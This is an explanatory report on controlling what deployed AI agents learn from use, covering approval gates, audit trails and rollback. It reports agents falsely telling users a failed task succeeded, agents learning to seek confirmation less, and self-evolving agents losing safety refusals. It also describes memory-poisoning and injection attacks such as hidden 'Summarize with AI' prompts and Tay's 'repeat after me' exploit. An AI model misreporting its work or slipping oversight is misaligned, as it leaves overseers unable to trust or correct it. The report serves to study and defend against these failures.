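# Human approval, audit trails and rollback for what AI systems learn in use

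## What a deployed AI system learns and how that learning can be controlled

Most AI assistants in commercial use run on large language models, programs that generate text in response to the text they receive. An agent is such a model working in a loop, where the model proposes a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. The model's behaviour comes from its weights, which are numbers set during training, and most companies don't change them once a product is in service. Many of these products still change with use, because they save users' corrections, notes on past conversations and procedures that worked, and use them in later tasks.

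A learned change is any lasting change to a deployed system's behaviour that comes from its use. Companies' usual methods of maintaining software are poorly suited to such changes. In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) pointed out that ordinary code stays fixed after release, so somebody understands it well enough to trace an error to its cause. They thought it unlikely that anyone understands "learning software", their term for software that changes its program in response to its interactions, that well. They had in mind neural networks that adjust themselves while running. Today's typical agent is easier to inspect in one respect, because much of what it learns is plain text stored outside the model. People can hold that text for approval, record its source and remove it later. Some products work this way, while others apply what they learn immediately.

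### From one interaction to a stored lesson

A hypothetical company has 40 offices that each receive 500 invoices a month, and a single AI agent checks all 20,000 against company policy. Every repair invoice must come with a work authorization form, which shows that someone with the authority to do so ordered the work. One night a pipe bursts, a plumber comes at once, and the bill arrives without the form. A clerk sensibly accepts it, but only because the repair was an emergency. The agent records the repair invoice, the missing form and the acceptance, but not the emergency, and infers a general rule that repair invoices should be accepted without the form.

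Repair invoices without the form make up 3% of the total, or 600 a month across the company. Only 120 of them come from real emergencies, and the new rule would let the other 480 through as well.

Nanonets offers agents that read invoices and turn a user's corrections into rules. Google Cloud's conference session *Self-evolving agents* presents a framework that feeds expert feedback into agents for complex finance workflows.

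The clerk's decision can affect later decisions without changing the model's weights. The system takes a candidate lesson from the interaction and writes it to a memory store, meaning files or a database outside the model. When a later task looks similar, the system fetches the lesson and adds it to the text that the model reads before answering. *Phronix* (2026) uses the term "harness" for the software that selects which stored items enter the model's input at each step. An item that the harness leaves out has no effect on that step.

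In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) describe one such system, a memory service called Spark that their own company develops. After each task, the agent takes an extra turn to review the conversation and any feedback, then writes one rule in the form "WHEN this situation, THEN this action". The entry also includes a title and a search question, phrased as a future agent might ask it during a task. Spark ranks entries by relevance and by a trust estimate, which changes as agents report whether an entry helped.

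They tested the method on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank and ran each task four times. The control agent could search about 700 policy documents but kept nothing between attempts. One learning agent was told after each task only whether it had succeeded. Another was also given the correct sequence of actions after each failure. With only right-or-wrong feedback, the open-weights model Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often as the control. With corrections, it succeeded 2.6 times as often and solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the control had never solved. Corrections also raised the success rate of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, from 0.248 to 0.397.

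These large gains explain why companies want agents that learn on the job. But the feedback in this experiment was never wrong, because a program compared the final state of the bank's database with a known answer. The clerk's acceptance of the plumber's bill is a poorer signal, since it was right for one particular invoice and came without a reason. No person checked what entered Spark's store. Automatic filters rejected malicious or low-value entries and merged duplicates, while other routines wrote new entries by generalising from clusters of old ones.

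Tablan and colleagues also list the drawbacks of putting lessons into the weights instead: it requires training infrastructure, the model may lose old abilities as it gains new ones, and every update needs a fresh round of evaluation and safety testing. A system that learns by writing notes can skip that testing, but it then lacks the safeguard the testing provides unless somebody adds another kind of check.

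### What form the change takes

How easily people can inspect and undo a learned change depends a good deal on its form. The table illustrates six forms with examples from the invoice agent.

| Form | Example | How readable | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | A supplier's account number | One line, easy to check against records | Correct or delete the entry |
| Preference | One office wants dates written day first | One line, and the user can confirm it | Overwrite or delete the entry |
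| Rule | If a repair invoice lacks the form, accept it | Easy to read, hard to see which cases it will catch | Delete it, then find the invoices it decided |
| Skill | A procedure for matching invoices to orders, with a script | The prose is readable, the script needs a programmer | Restore the previous version |
| Prompt edit | A new sentence in the agent's standing instructions | Readable, but it may affect any task | Restore the previous text |
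| New weights | A model retrained on past invoice decisions | Not readable as statements | Return to the earlier weights, or retrain |

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) sort stored items in a similar way in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. Their scale runs from passive evidence through preferences, policies and skills to commitments that the agent can execute. They argue that a wrong item does more harm the more power it has to cause action, so a procedure needs stronger guarantees than a note. Current systems rarely distinguish the two, and use the same machinery to store and retrieve both.

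Learned rules, which are general instructions such as "if X, do Y", are misleading because they are easy to read. Anyone at the company can understand "accept repair invoices without the form", but the wording doesn't show that four out of five matching invoices are not emergencies.

A skill is longer. *SoK* (2026), a review of agent skills, counts written playbooks, executable scripts and plugins distributed through marketplaces as skills. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (2026) describes a customer-support skill that consists mainly of a manual in ordinary prose. The staff who own the task edit the manual and keep it under version control, which stores every past version of a file. The skill also includes small programs that enforce its most important constraint, so a badly worded edit to the manual cannot disable that constraint.

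Some systems use a second program, a prompt optimizer, to rewrite the agent's instructions based on experience. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026), a Carnegie Mellon University thesis, examines whether the optimizer can itself learn from one task to the next. If it does, a reviewer who reads only the agent's instructions will miss changes in how the optimizer writes them.

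New weights are the hardest form to govern, and a little notation makes the reason plain. Let $M$ be the model, $x$ the task and $t$ the text of a skill. An agent that reads the skill during the task produces

$$y = M(x \oplus t),$$

where $\oplus$ joins the two texts. Take $t$ away and the next output is simply $M(x)$, as it was before the agent learned anything. *Skill-to-LoRA* (2026) aims to keep the behaviour that $t$ produces while the agent no longer reads the full text, which saves processing. LoRA is a method of training a small set of add-on weights, so the agent in effect computes $M'(x)$ with an altered model $M'$. An operator who has kept the add-on separate can detach the whole of it. Nobody can open it and strike out one sentence.

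### Whom the change affects

The scope of a learned change is the set of people it affects, which may be one user, a team, one customer organisation or everyone. The invoice rule wrongly accepts 12 invoices a month if it applies only in the clerk's own office, and 480 if it applies in all 40 offices. Errors in shared rules can also spread into other rules and cause further mistakes.

The clerk's decision widened from one invoice to every repair invoice without a form, and from one office to the whole company. A reviewer might accept either step and refuse the other. For example, the company could allow missing forms in real emergencies everywhere, or let one office with an unusual landlord skip the form for routine repairs.

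Systems differ in how widely they apply a lesson. When a user corrects a value for a particular vendor, Nanonets automatically limits the resulting rule to that vendor. Spark makes each lesson available to every agent connected to the same memory, across users and models, though an operator can divide a server into isolated domains. Such limits are hardest to set when the lesson is stored in a model's weights. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that one set of weights may serve millions of users, with no way to distinguish between them at that level. Ding and colleagues propose a principle called scope non-expansion, under which a system may narrow the scope of a stored item but must never widen it silently. The invoice agent broke that principle when it applied one office's exception to the other 39.

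### Approving an action and approving a learned change

Many agents already stop and ask before they do something consequential. An assistant may show a user a finished email and wait for permission to send it. The user can see the recipient and the wording, and a "yes" covers that one message. Permission to always send such emails would also cover messages that nobody has written yet.

The clerk could approve the plumber's bill knowing only about one burst pipe, but a reviewer approving the rule needs to know how often an invoice with a missing form is for a real emergency. Any one office sees about 15 such invoices a month, three of them for real emergencies, and a clerk who happens to remember those three could easily think the rule sound. The clerk was right to approve the payment, but the agent was wrong to treat that as approval of a policy.

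Wording is one way to distinguish a lasting rule from a one-off instruction. Nanonets advises users who want a lasting rule to write "always", "whenever" or "for this vendor", and to avoid "this time". That helps when people phrase their instructions carefully, but a clerk who just clicks "accept" gives no sign of whether the decision should become a rule.

Requiring approval for actions also offers weak protection if the agent can learn freely, because a learned rule can change which actions need approval. One Nanonets sample rule requires the agent to ask before any payment above 10,000 dollars, but a rule can also remove such a check. Ding and colleagues cite research in which ordinary interactions gradually made an agent less likely to ask for confirmation and widened the range of actions it would take.

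### Approval gate, audit trail and rollback

An approval gate stops an AI system from using a learned change until a person accepts it. At the invoice company, the rule about missing forms would wait as a draft while the agent kept returning incomplete invoices. A reviewer could reject the draft, limit it to one office, or restore the missing condition so that the agent accepts the invoice if the repair was an emergency and requests the form afterwards.

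An audit trail is a time-ordered record of every learned change, including who approved it and how it was later edited. It also records each change's provenance, meaning the session, user, agent and earlier entries behind it. If an auditor asks in June why the agent paid for a repair that nobody authorized, the auditor should be able to trace the payment to the learned rule behind it, and the rule to the one clerk and one burst pipe in March that it came from.

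Rollback returns the system to an earlier state of what it has learned. Deleting the rule stops new mistakes but doesn't recover the money already lost. To recover it, the company needs a list of the invoices that the agent accepted because of the rule, so rollback depends heavily on the audit trail. Ding and colleagues ask that every action link to the stored records that justified it, so that anyone who finds a bad record has a limited list of decisions to repair. They found some form of rollback in only 27 of the 435 works they examined, fewer than for any other stage in the life of a stored item.

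That scarcity may be reasonable. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that much of what agents store is disposable, that a user can overwrite a wrong preference, and that fine-grained controls in a trusted single-user setting may add overhead without reducing risk. But they argue that leaving out the controls needs defending when a system both keeps information and acts on it with real consequences. A payment rule for 40 offices plainly meets that condition, unlike one user's date format.

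### Tay

The best-known early warning about systems that learn from the public is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew after about 16 hours because it was posting racist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft intended Tay to learn, and wrote in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) that it had expected the bot to get better through more interaction. It is much less clear how much Tay did learn from users in those hours.

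Tay had a function that repeated whatever a user sent after the words "repeat after me". In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), Davi Ottenheimer reported that he had analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that dictation almost always caused the offensive ones. Russell Thomas, a doctoral student at George Mason University, at first believed that the dictated phrases had entered Tay's language system and resurfaced in later conversations. He withdrew this claim in an update to his post on Exploring Possibility Space (2016) because he had found no evidence that Tay reused the phrases. He did find one offensive reply that did not follow dictation, and he attributed it to Tay clumsily building sentences from a large body of text. He also stressed that he had never seen Tay's code.

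By contrast, according to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, users' messages served as training data, and Tay went on to repeat the abuse unprompted to innocent users. Dictation is the better-supported explanation for most of the tweets because anyone could read the threads at the time, but those threads don't rule out that Tay also learned from users. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability it did not name and, according to a report carried by Public Radio Tulsa (2016), declined to give NPR details of how it wrote the algorithm. A public record linking each tweet to the stored text behind it would have settled whether Tay learned the abuse or only repeated it on request.

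A week after the launch, Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, discussed remedies in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot* (2016). Others had already suggested some, including keeping newly learned material out of public posts and having a person moderate what the bot said. He thought these would not fix the root problem, which was that Tay had no idea what it was saying. He proposed instead that Tay call out users who were manipulating it and name the source of each newly learned "fact" whenever it used one in a public tweet. He guessed that the embarrassment would stop even the nastiest attacks.

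## How errors in shared learned rules compound

A faulty learned rule can do far more harm than the mistake it came from. It applies to many cases and adds to a growing collection of rules. Agents also copy work they did under the rule, and they can infer the rule again from that work even after someone has deleted it. The effects of wide scope and large numbers of rules follow from simple arithmetic. Experiments show that agents copy old errors, but there is much less evidence that deleted rules return.

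### One rule in many offices

The faulty invoice rule wrongly accepts 12 invoices a month in each office that uses it. If it applies in $k$ offices and stays in use for $t$ months, the number of wrong decisions is

$$W = 12kt.$$

Because of one burst pipe, the 40 offices together wrongly accept 480 invoices a month. Nobody notices from March until June, by which time the company has wrongly accepted 1,440.

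A shared memory store also exposes every office to misreadings made in any other. Suppose each office has a 1% chance of producing this rule from a misread decision, independently of the others. If every office's agent learns separately, the expected number of offices with the rule is 0.4, which means about five wrong decisions a month across the company. If the agents share a store, a single misreading puts the rule in all 40 offices. The chance of at least one misreading is $1-0.99^{40}$, or 33%, so the expected number of wrong decisions rises to about 159 a month, 33 times as many as with separate learning.

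Useful rules spread in the same way, which is why companies share them. A shared fault may also be noticed sooner, since an accountant is more likely to spot 480 odd payments than 12, and one deletion stops it everywhere. So the larger number of errors doesn't mean that offices should learn separately, but it does make checking more valuable for rules that apply more widely. A reviewer needs about the same time to examine the rule for one office as for all of them, but rejecting it prevents 40 times as many errors if it would have applied in every office.

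### Many rules in one store

An agent that learns one rule a week has about 50 after a year. If each rule is faulty with probability $p$, and faults are independent of each other, the chance of at least one faulty rule among $n$ is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For $p = 0.02$ and $n = 50$, the chance that at least one rule is faulty is 64%. With 200 rules it is 98%. A review process that halved the fault rate to 1% would lower the chance for 50 rules to 39%, which is still considerable.

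Faults are likely to cluster rather than occur independently, because one model usually writes all the rules, often from the corrections of the same few people. In an extreme case, all 50 rules depend on one reading of the policy manual. There is then a 2% chance that all 50 are faulty, and otherwise none are. The expected number of faulty rules is one whether or not faults cluster, but clustering makes it more likely that a store has no faulty rules, and it means that a store with any faulty rules tends to have many more of them.

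A faulty rule can be true in the case that produced it. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) tested lessons that agents wrote after finishing a task. It added each lesson to the agent's instructions and compared the result with the original agent. Many lessons helped with similar tasks but did harm on tasks just outside their scope. Broad, vaguely worded lessons did the most harm. Some harmful lessons contained a valid rule that was applied too widely, and narrowing the rule could reduce the harm while keeping the benefit. The invoice rule has this fault because it would be sound if it mentioned emergencies.

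In the same experiments, errors could build up as agents added lessons one after another, especially when each lesson was tested only on whether it improved the task it came from. The invoice rule would pass that test because it gives the right answer for the plumber's bill.

Agents can also spoil good lessons by rewriting them. Many memory systems periodically merge and condense what they hold. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that memory became more useful over the first updates and then less so, often ending up worse than no memory. In one test, the lessons came from correct solutions, but GPT-5.4 still failed on 54% of the puzzles it had previously solved without memory. Checking the original solutions would not have prevented this, because the damage happened in the summarising.

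A false statement in an agent's notes can survive contrary evidence. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent that rewrote its notes after every step of a simulated science task. The agent wrongly noted that it was in the bathroom and that an empty metal pot contained an unknown substance. When it observed that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty, it corrected only the location. It repeated the claim about the pot through several more updates, and later got the location wrong again. Choi and colleagues picked this episode afterwards as an illustration, so it shows that such errors can persist but not how often they do.

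Condensing also makes a rule harder to check later. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory systems, points out that stored procedures can lose the evidence that justified them. A workflow that succeeded through a shortcut specific to one test may be stored as a general skill. A reviewer who sees only the finished rule about repair invoices cannot tell that it was based entirely on one emergency.

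### Agents copy their own mistakes

An agent can repeat an old error without any written rule. Many systems keep records of past tasks and, when a new task arrives, show the model the most similar ones as examples. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied agents whose examples come from their own past work. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, an effect they call "experience-following". This helps when the stored work was right, but when it was wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error, and the new faulty record then becomes an example for later tasks.

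They tested three agents, mostly running on the small model GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records, AgentDriver predicts the path a car should take, and the CIC-IoT agent identifies attacks on networked devices. Each began with a small set of records. Xiong and colleagues then compared four policies for adding new ones:

| Which new records the agent kept | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT agent |
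|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model judged good | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that matched the known right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The figures are success rates over the whole run. The driving agent and the patient-records agent did worse when they kept every new record than when they added none, and the network agent did about the same either way. Adding records selectively could work much better than either. But when a language model judged which records to add, the driving agent did worse than it would have with only its original 180 records.

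Low success could mean that errors are spreading or just that later tasks are harder. To separate the two explanations, Xiong and colleagues ran a second version of AgentDriver that retrieved the same past cases for each task, but with a correct path in place of the one the agent had produced. Any difference in performance therefore came from errors in the stored work. A gap appeared immediately under every policy for keeping records, and it widened over time when the agent kept all its records or those a language model had approved. With the strictest filter, the agent started behind the version with correct paths, gradually caught up and passed it after roughly 2,000 tasks.

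Xiong and colleagues call their strictest filter human evaluation, but they simulated it by comparing each output with the known answer. Real reviewers make mistakes and often have no answer to compare with, so the last row of the table is closer to an upper limit on what human approval could achieve. A weak judge can also do damage when it removes records. Deleting the records that seemed least useful raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% when usefulness was measured against the known answers, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model judged usefulness. Other self-improvement loops that rely on a noisy judge have a similar weakness.

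The agent copies more as the store of records grows, because a larger store is more likely to hold a near match, and the agent follows near matches closely. When the store is small, it often holds nothing similar to the task, so the agent has to work out its own answer. In the invoice company, an agent with three months of records from 40 offices will nearly always find an earlier repair invoice that looks just like the new one.

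### How a deleted rule can return

If the company deletes the faulty invoice rule in June, its records will still show that the agent accepted 600 repair invoices a month without a form. An agent that looks for patterns in those records will find 1,800 acceptances over three months and could easily infer that repair invoices don't need the form. This new rule would seem better supported than the original, which was based on one case, but the original rule produced nearly all of the 1,800 acceptances.

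Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this process error reproduction. They write the chain as

$$s_{\text{old}} \rightarrow e \rightarrow H \rightarrow s_{\text{new}}.$$

Here $s_{\text{old}}$ is a stored rule, $e$ is the record of a task the agent carried out with the rule in view, $H$ is the set of records from which it later draws lessons, and $s_{\text{new}}$ is the new rule. The old rule can influence the new one through the record of what the agent did, even if the old rule itself isn't in $H$. Deleting $s_{\text{old}}$ doesn't change the records or any rules the agent has already derived from them, so undoing the damage takes more than removing that one entry.

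Wang and colleagues split the chance of this happening in a single round of rule-writing into parts. Let $q$ be the probability that $H$ includes work done with a faulty rule in view, $\alpha$ the probability that the new rule is then faulty, and $\eta$ the probability that such a rule enters the memory store. The probability of all three is

$$q\,\alpha\,\eta.$$

With invented values of $q = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\eta = 1$, a faulty rule of this kind enters the store in 20% of rounds. An approval gate that stopped three quarters of these rules would lower $\eta$ to 0.25 and the rate to 5%. It should also lower $q$ in later rounds, since fewer faulty rules would shape the work. A company could instead lower $q$ directly by excluding records made under rules it has since withdrawn, if it knows which records those are.

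Their experiments compared agents that learned over ten rounds of 50 training tasks each. After every round they froze the memory and tested the agents on separate tasks. They used three sets of tasks (household chores in a text simulation, online shopping and elementary science) and three models, giving nine combinations. In the table, "rules" includes summaries and skills.

| What the memory store kept | Average success |
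|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Rules | 49.0% |
| Rules and task records | 49.3% |
| Task records | 53.5% |
| Task records, with fresh guidance written for each task and then discarded | 59.9% |

Wang and colleagues call the last design Anti-Persistence. When a task arrives, the agent retrieves similar records and chooses whether to read them directly or write guidance from them. The guidance might be a pattern to imitate, a plan, or a list of mistakes to avoid. The agent uses the guidance once and then discards it, keeping only the record of the task and its outcome.

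This design beat stored rules in all nine combinations, but it also had a component that learned which kind of guidance worked best, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of storage. In a narrower test that isolates it better, Wang and colleagues let the agent write guidance in the usual way and varied only whether it kept that guidance for later tasks. The agent succeeded more often when it discarded the guidance, in all four combinations tested. The gain was 28 points on household tasks and 12 on shopping with Llama-4-Scout, and 3 and 7 points with Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger model on the same tasks.

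Stored rules can still be useful. Agents with only stored rules did better than agents with no memory in all nine combinations. Gemma-4-31B-it did best on the science tasks when it kept both rules and records, at 56.3% against 54.1% for Anti-Persistence. In another test, on 30 tasks involving everyday apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 23% without any skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. Compared with having no skills, it completed about five more tasks with the correct skills and about one fewer with the wrong ones. An agent sometimes tries something else when its instructions don't work.

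Having GPT-5.5 assess each new skill before it entered the store also raised success on the shopping tasks from 38.7% to 46.0% for the agent that relied on stored rules. But adding the screened skills to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56% to 44%. A rule that passes screening may still be worse than guidance written for the particular task.

None of these success rates shows that errors pass from old rules to new ones. To test this, Wang and colleagues traced which stored rules the agent had in view when it produced each record, and which records it later used to write new rules. They flagged a rule as harmful if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, rules descended from a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged than other rules were, by as much as 55 percentage points.

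This is weak evidence of cause and effect. An agent may retrieve certain rules mainly for hard tasks, which would make both the old rule and the rules derived from it look harmful even if neither caused a failure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also lack the group sizes needed to judge how much of the gap could be due to chance. They do not claim that errors must grow over time. It is clear from how these systems work that a deleted rule can return through the rules derived from it, but this analysis does not show how often that happens.

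Discarding guidance after use would also make human approval harder, because reviewers would have no lasting rule to read and the agent might write slightly different guidance for each of 600 invoices. The company could still examine the records behind the guidance, but it would then be approving evidence rather than rules. It could also save each piece of guidance for auditors without letting the agent reuse it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their agent also loses the benefit of reusing knowledge that has proved reliable.

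### When useful lessons weaken safety

An agent can become less safe even as its success rate rises. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through a collection of real software problems for three rounds and write down strategies that helped. They tested it on requests for harmful code before and after. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without stored strategies and 54.4% with them in view, and the share for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights did not change, and nobody had planted anything in its memory.

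A second experiment simulated a customer-service agent that remembered its past actions and the ratings they received. The agent was given ten test requests every ten rounds, and its behaviour was stable for the first 50 rounds. Then it granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating. As with the plumber's bill, it drew a bad general lesson from a single favourable response, concluding that refunds lead to high ratings. By round 60 its safety had fallen sharply.

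They also wrote 40 test cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history in which some shortcut had earned good feedback. In one case, a medical agent had earned good feedback by reassuring anxious patients, and when a patient reported having been shot, it offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases with the histories and never without them, which shows that the histories caused the behaviour. Shao and colleagues designed the histories to elicit the shortcuts, so the 60% isn't an estimate of how often deployed agents go wrong.

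Other forms of learned change showed the same pattern. Models that trained on tasks they had invented became gradually less safe, even when those tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. Agents that wrote software tools and reused them in a later task did so unsafely in 65.5% of test cases, averaged over eight models. In one example, an agent wrote a tool to remove personal details from customer data and then used it on medical data. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which someone could use to identify patients. It had worked on the customer data, but the agent did not check whether it would also work on medical data.

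An automatic optimiser revised a coding agent's procedure so that it produced three answers and combined them into one. The share of harmful requests that the agent refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the combining step preferred detailed answers, and the harmful answers were often more detailed. The new procedure did not mention safety, so a reviewer reading it would probably have approved it. Reading a proposed change is a poor way to catch such effects, which appear only when someone tests the changed agent on requests it should refuse.

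Shao and colleagues tried telling agents to treat memories as references and decide independently each time. For the coding agent, refusals recovered from 54.4% to 66.9%, and successful requests for harmful code fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. In the cases with tempting histories, unsafe behaviour fell from 71.8% to 51.4% on average. The instruction is easy to add and worth including, but the agents were still much less safe than when they started.

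### Rules that were right when the agent learned them

A rule can also become faulty after it is stored. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Experience Rot* with a small calendar, task list and mail program, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar used the heading "attendees" for a meeting's participants and the other used "guests". One group of agents did two similar tasks on the same version. A second group did the first task on one version and the second task on the other, without being told of the change. A third group did only the second task.

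Xu and colleagues ran six models. In the condition where the documentation gave the range of a setting but not its meaning, agents with no experience succeeded 63% of the time by guessing. Agents with valid experience succeeded every time. Agents whose experience was out of date after a change succeeded 23% of the time, much less often than agents with no experience.

Complete documentation didn't solve the problem. With it, beginners succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, depending on the type of change, while agents with outdated experience succeeded in 26% to 49%. The experienced agents rarely looked anything up before acting. In some runs, the tool's description listed the new heading "guests", but they still wrote "attendees". The calendar accepted the request and saved a meeting with no participants. In 347 of the 348 failures with complete documentation, the agent told the user it had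 done the task.

Those false reports matter for any system that learns from its own results, because an agent that mistakes a failed attempt for a success may store it as another good example. The failure was also worse when the agent had more past experience, and it appeared whether the agent kept that experience as conversation history, notes or skills.

Approval gates are poorly suited to catching rules that later become outdated, because a careful reviewer would have been right to accept them at the time. Outdated rules also violate the assumption behind the 64% figure that errors are independent. If 50 rules describe how to use one accounting program, a single update can make many of them wrong at once in every office that shares them.

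Memory systems often miss such changes because they revise an entry only when new information reaches the agent. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) calls this "trigger blindness". If the finance department updates a supplier's bank account in its own database and no message goes to the invoice agent, the agent won't know to correct its stored copy. The old entry still matches the supplier's name, so the system will keep retrieving it. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) describes agents that act on an outdated memory even when they already have the current, authoritative information.

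Agents don't always follow stored information, however. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), one memory design retrieved the correct, most recent value in 55 test episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. When the experimenters made some stored records out of date, only one of the designs they compared showed a statistically significant loss. Xu and colleagues found much larger losses, but their old and new tasks were nearly identical, which is when copying is most likely. An agent handling thousands of similar invoices is closer to that setting than an assistant that rarely gets the same question twice.

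In Xu and colleagues' tests, announcing that a service had changed barely improved results. Having the agent read back what it had saved worked, but required more than twice as many calls to the model. They also found that if an agent's history included one example of checking, the agent copied the check along with the rest of the procedure, which removed most of the loss. So a company might store "enter the participants, then confirm that the meeting lists them" instead of just "enter the participants". Agents with little time or budget may still skip the check. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) found that agents allowed only a few checks often relied on an inherited restriction after its source had been withdrawn.

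### Planted memories

Errors can also be planted deliberately. In memory poisoning, someone puts false or harmful content in a memory store so that later tasks trust it. Agents read a lot of text written by strangers, including emails, web pages and suppliers' notes on invoices. If a supplier writes on an invoice that head office has waived the form for its repairs, an agent might save that as company policy. Weeks later the agent retrieves the entry alongside genuine policies, and unless the store records provenance, nothing shows that the entry came from the supplier who benefits from it.

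Poisoning is hard to catch by approving actions because the payment comes later than the text that caused it. The agent may do nothing unusual when the suspicious text arrives, and by the time it tries to make the payment, the text is no longer in view. A person who approves learned changes has a better chance of catching the false policy, because it has to pass review before it can affect anything, and the reviewer can ask where it came from.

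An attacker may not need special access to add malicious records to a shared store. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents*, acted as ordinary users who could only send requests to an agent and read its replies. On average, more than 95% of their attempts got a malicious record into the memory that the agent also used for other people. Separate stores for each user would have confined such records to the attacker's own account.

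Agents are also poor at recognising harmful material that they adopt as tools. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to turn each one into a reusable tool. The most cautious of six models refused 7.3% of the samples, and two models refused only 0.3%. Adding one sentence that told the agent to assess safety first raised the refusal rate to about 69% for the two models they retested. Nearly a third of the harmful projects still got through, and an agent that shares its tools would pass them on to everyone it shares them with.

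Planting also happens outside the laboratory. In February 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a document could make Google's Gemini assistant save false facts about a user who asked for a summary of it. Google rated the risk as low, and Gemini notified users when it saved a memory, so an attentive user could have spotted and deleted the entry. A year later, Microsoft's security researchers reported that businesses were trying something similar for commercial advantage. "Summarize with AI" buttons on some websites contained hidden prompts asking the visitor's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over about two months, Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

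Microsoft counted poisoning attempts, but not how many assistants gave biased advice as a result, and it had already added protections to its own Copilot. GitHub gave its coding agents false memories in a test and reports that poisoning can fail when agents check a memory against its source before using it. That defence works best when there is an authoritative source, such as the current code. There is no such source for a claim that one supplier is especially trustworthy, and an assistant that has stored the claim can repeat it for months as though it were the user's own opinion.

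## How a proposed change reaches a human reviewer

Reviewers can judge a proposed rule only from what the system shows them, and the rule's wording is not enough. Some systems automatically list the past cases the rule would have affected. Others show the old and new wording side by side, or give the reviewer a completely rewritten memory store.

### Drafting and checking a rule

In August 2026, Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google Cloud described Agent Gym, a framework that lets experts correct an agent without a software engineer. Their paper, *AGENT GYM*, points out that an expert who spots a recurring mistake usually has to describe it to an engineer, who interprets the description, changes the agent's code or instructions and redeploys the agent. Agent Gym instead leaves the agent unchanged, passes its finished output through a separate layer of correction rules and keeps the original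 alongside the corrected version.

The expert opens a case, looks at the agent's decision and the data behind it, and explains in plain language what was wrong. A language model then drafts a rule, using the expert's comment, the case, the existing rules and a "rules book" that sets out the company's policy. The rule consists of an action and the conditions under which it applies. Ordinary code tests the conditions, so the same rule always applies to the same cases. The action may set a field to a fixed value or ask a model to work out new values. If the agent rejected a document too early, the action can have a model carry on from where the agent stopped. When the action uses a model, the reviewer knows exactly which cases the rule will apply to, but not exactly what the model will write.

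Before the expert decides, code puts the draft through three checks:

1. The rule must have a valid format.
2. It must match the case that the expert complained about. If it doesn't, the model broadens the conditions.
3. Code runs the conditions on a sample of other cases and lists every match. If there are any, the model adds conditions to exclude them, such as a vendor's name, a range of amounts or a type of service.

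The cycle runs up to three times. If the rule still catches other cases, the expert sees it with a warning. The expert can also ask for changes, and each new version goes through the same checks. No rule takes effect until a person approves it. After approval, the software looks for conflicts with existing rules, backs up the whole rule collection, and saves the new rule with the approver's name, the date and the cases it was meant for.

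### Why code runs the checks

Omran and colleagues used code to check each rule, instead of an instruction in the model's prompt, so that the model cannot bypass the checks. A model might overlook such an instruction or report a check that it never ran. The agents in Xu and colleagues' calendar tests, for example, reported success after nearly every failure. Code also applies the same checks whichever model wrote the draft.

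Other systems also separate writing a change from accepting it. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), the agent writes a candidate rule, but the surrounding software keeps it only if it passes a test against evidence. *EMMA* (2026) describes a memory shared by several agents. Code limits the memory's size and blocks entries that copy the answer to a task. An edit to an agent's prompt must keep most of the existing text. If the code rejects an edit, it returns the reason and the model tries again. After repeated rejections, the memory stays unchanged.

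Code can only check what somebody has written down as a test. Omran and colleagues say their loop "guarantees rule correctness", which is too strong. The loop guarantees that the rule is well formed, and it finds other matches in a sample. The expert still has to decide whether the rule is good policy.

AllPath is an agent that trades stocks with simulated money at live market prices. Each night it reviews its day and proposes changes to its own strategies. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the agent made six proposals during two and a half weeks in which a human had to approve changes. All six passed the code's checks, but the operator vetoed two, both of which would have bought more semiconductor stock after a price rise. The operator thought the industry was cyclical and preferred to wait for lower prices, a consideration that was not in the proposals.

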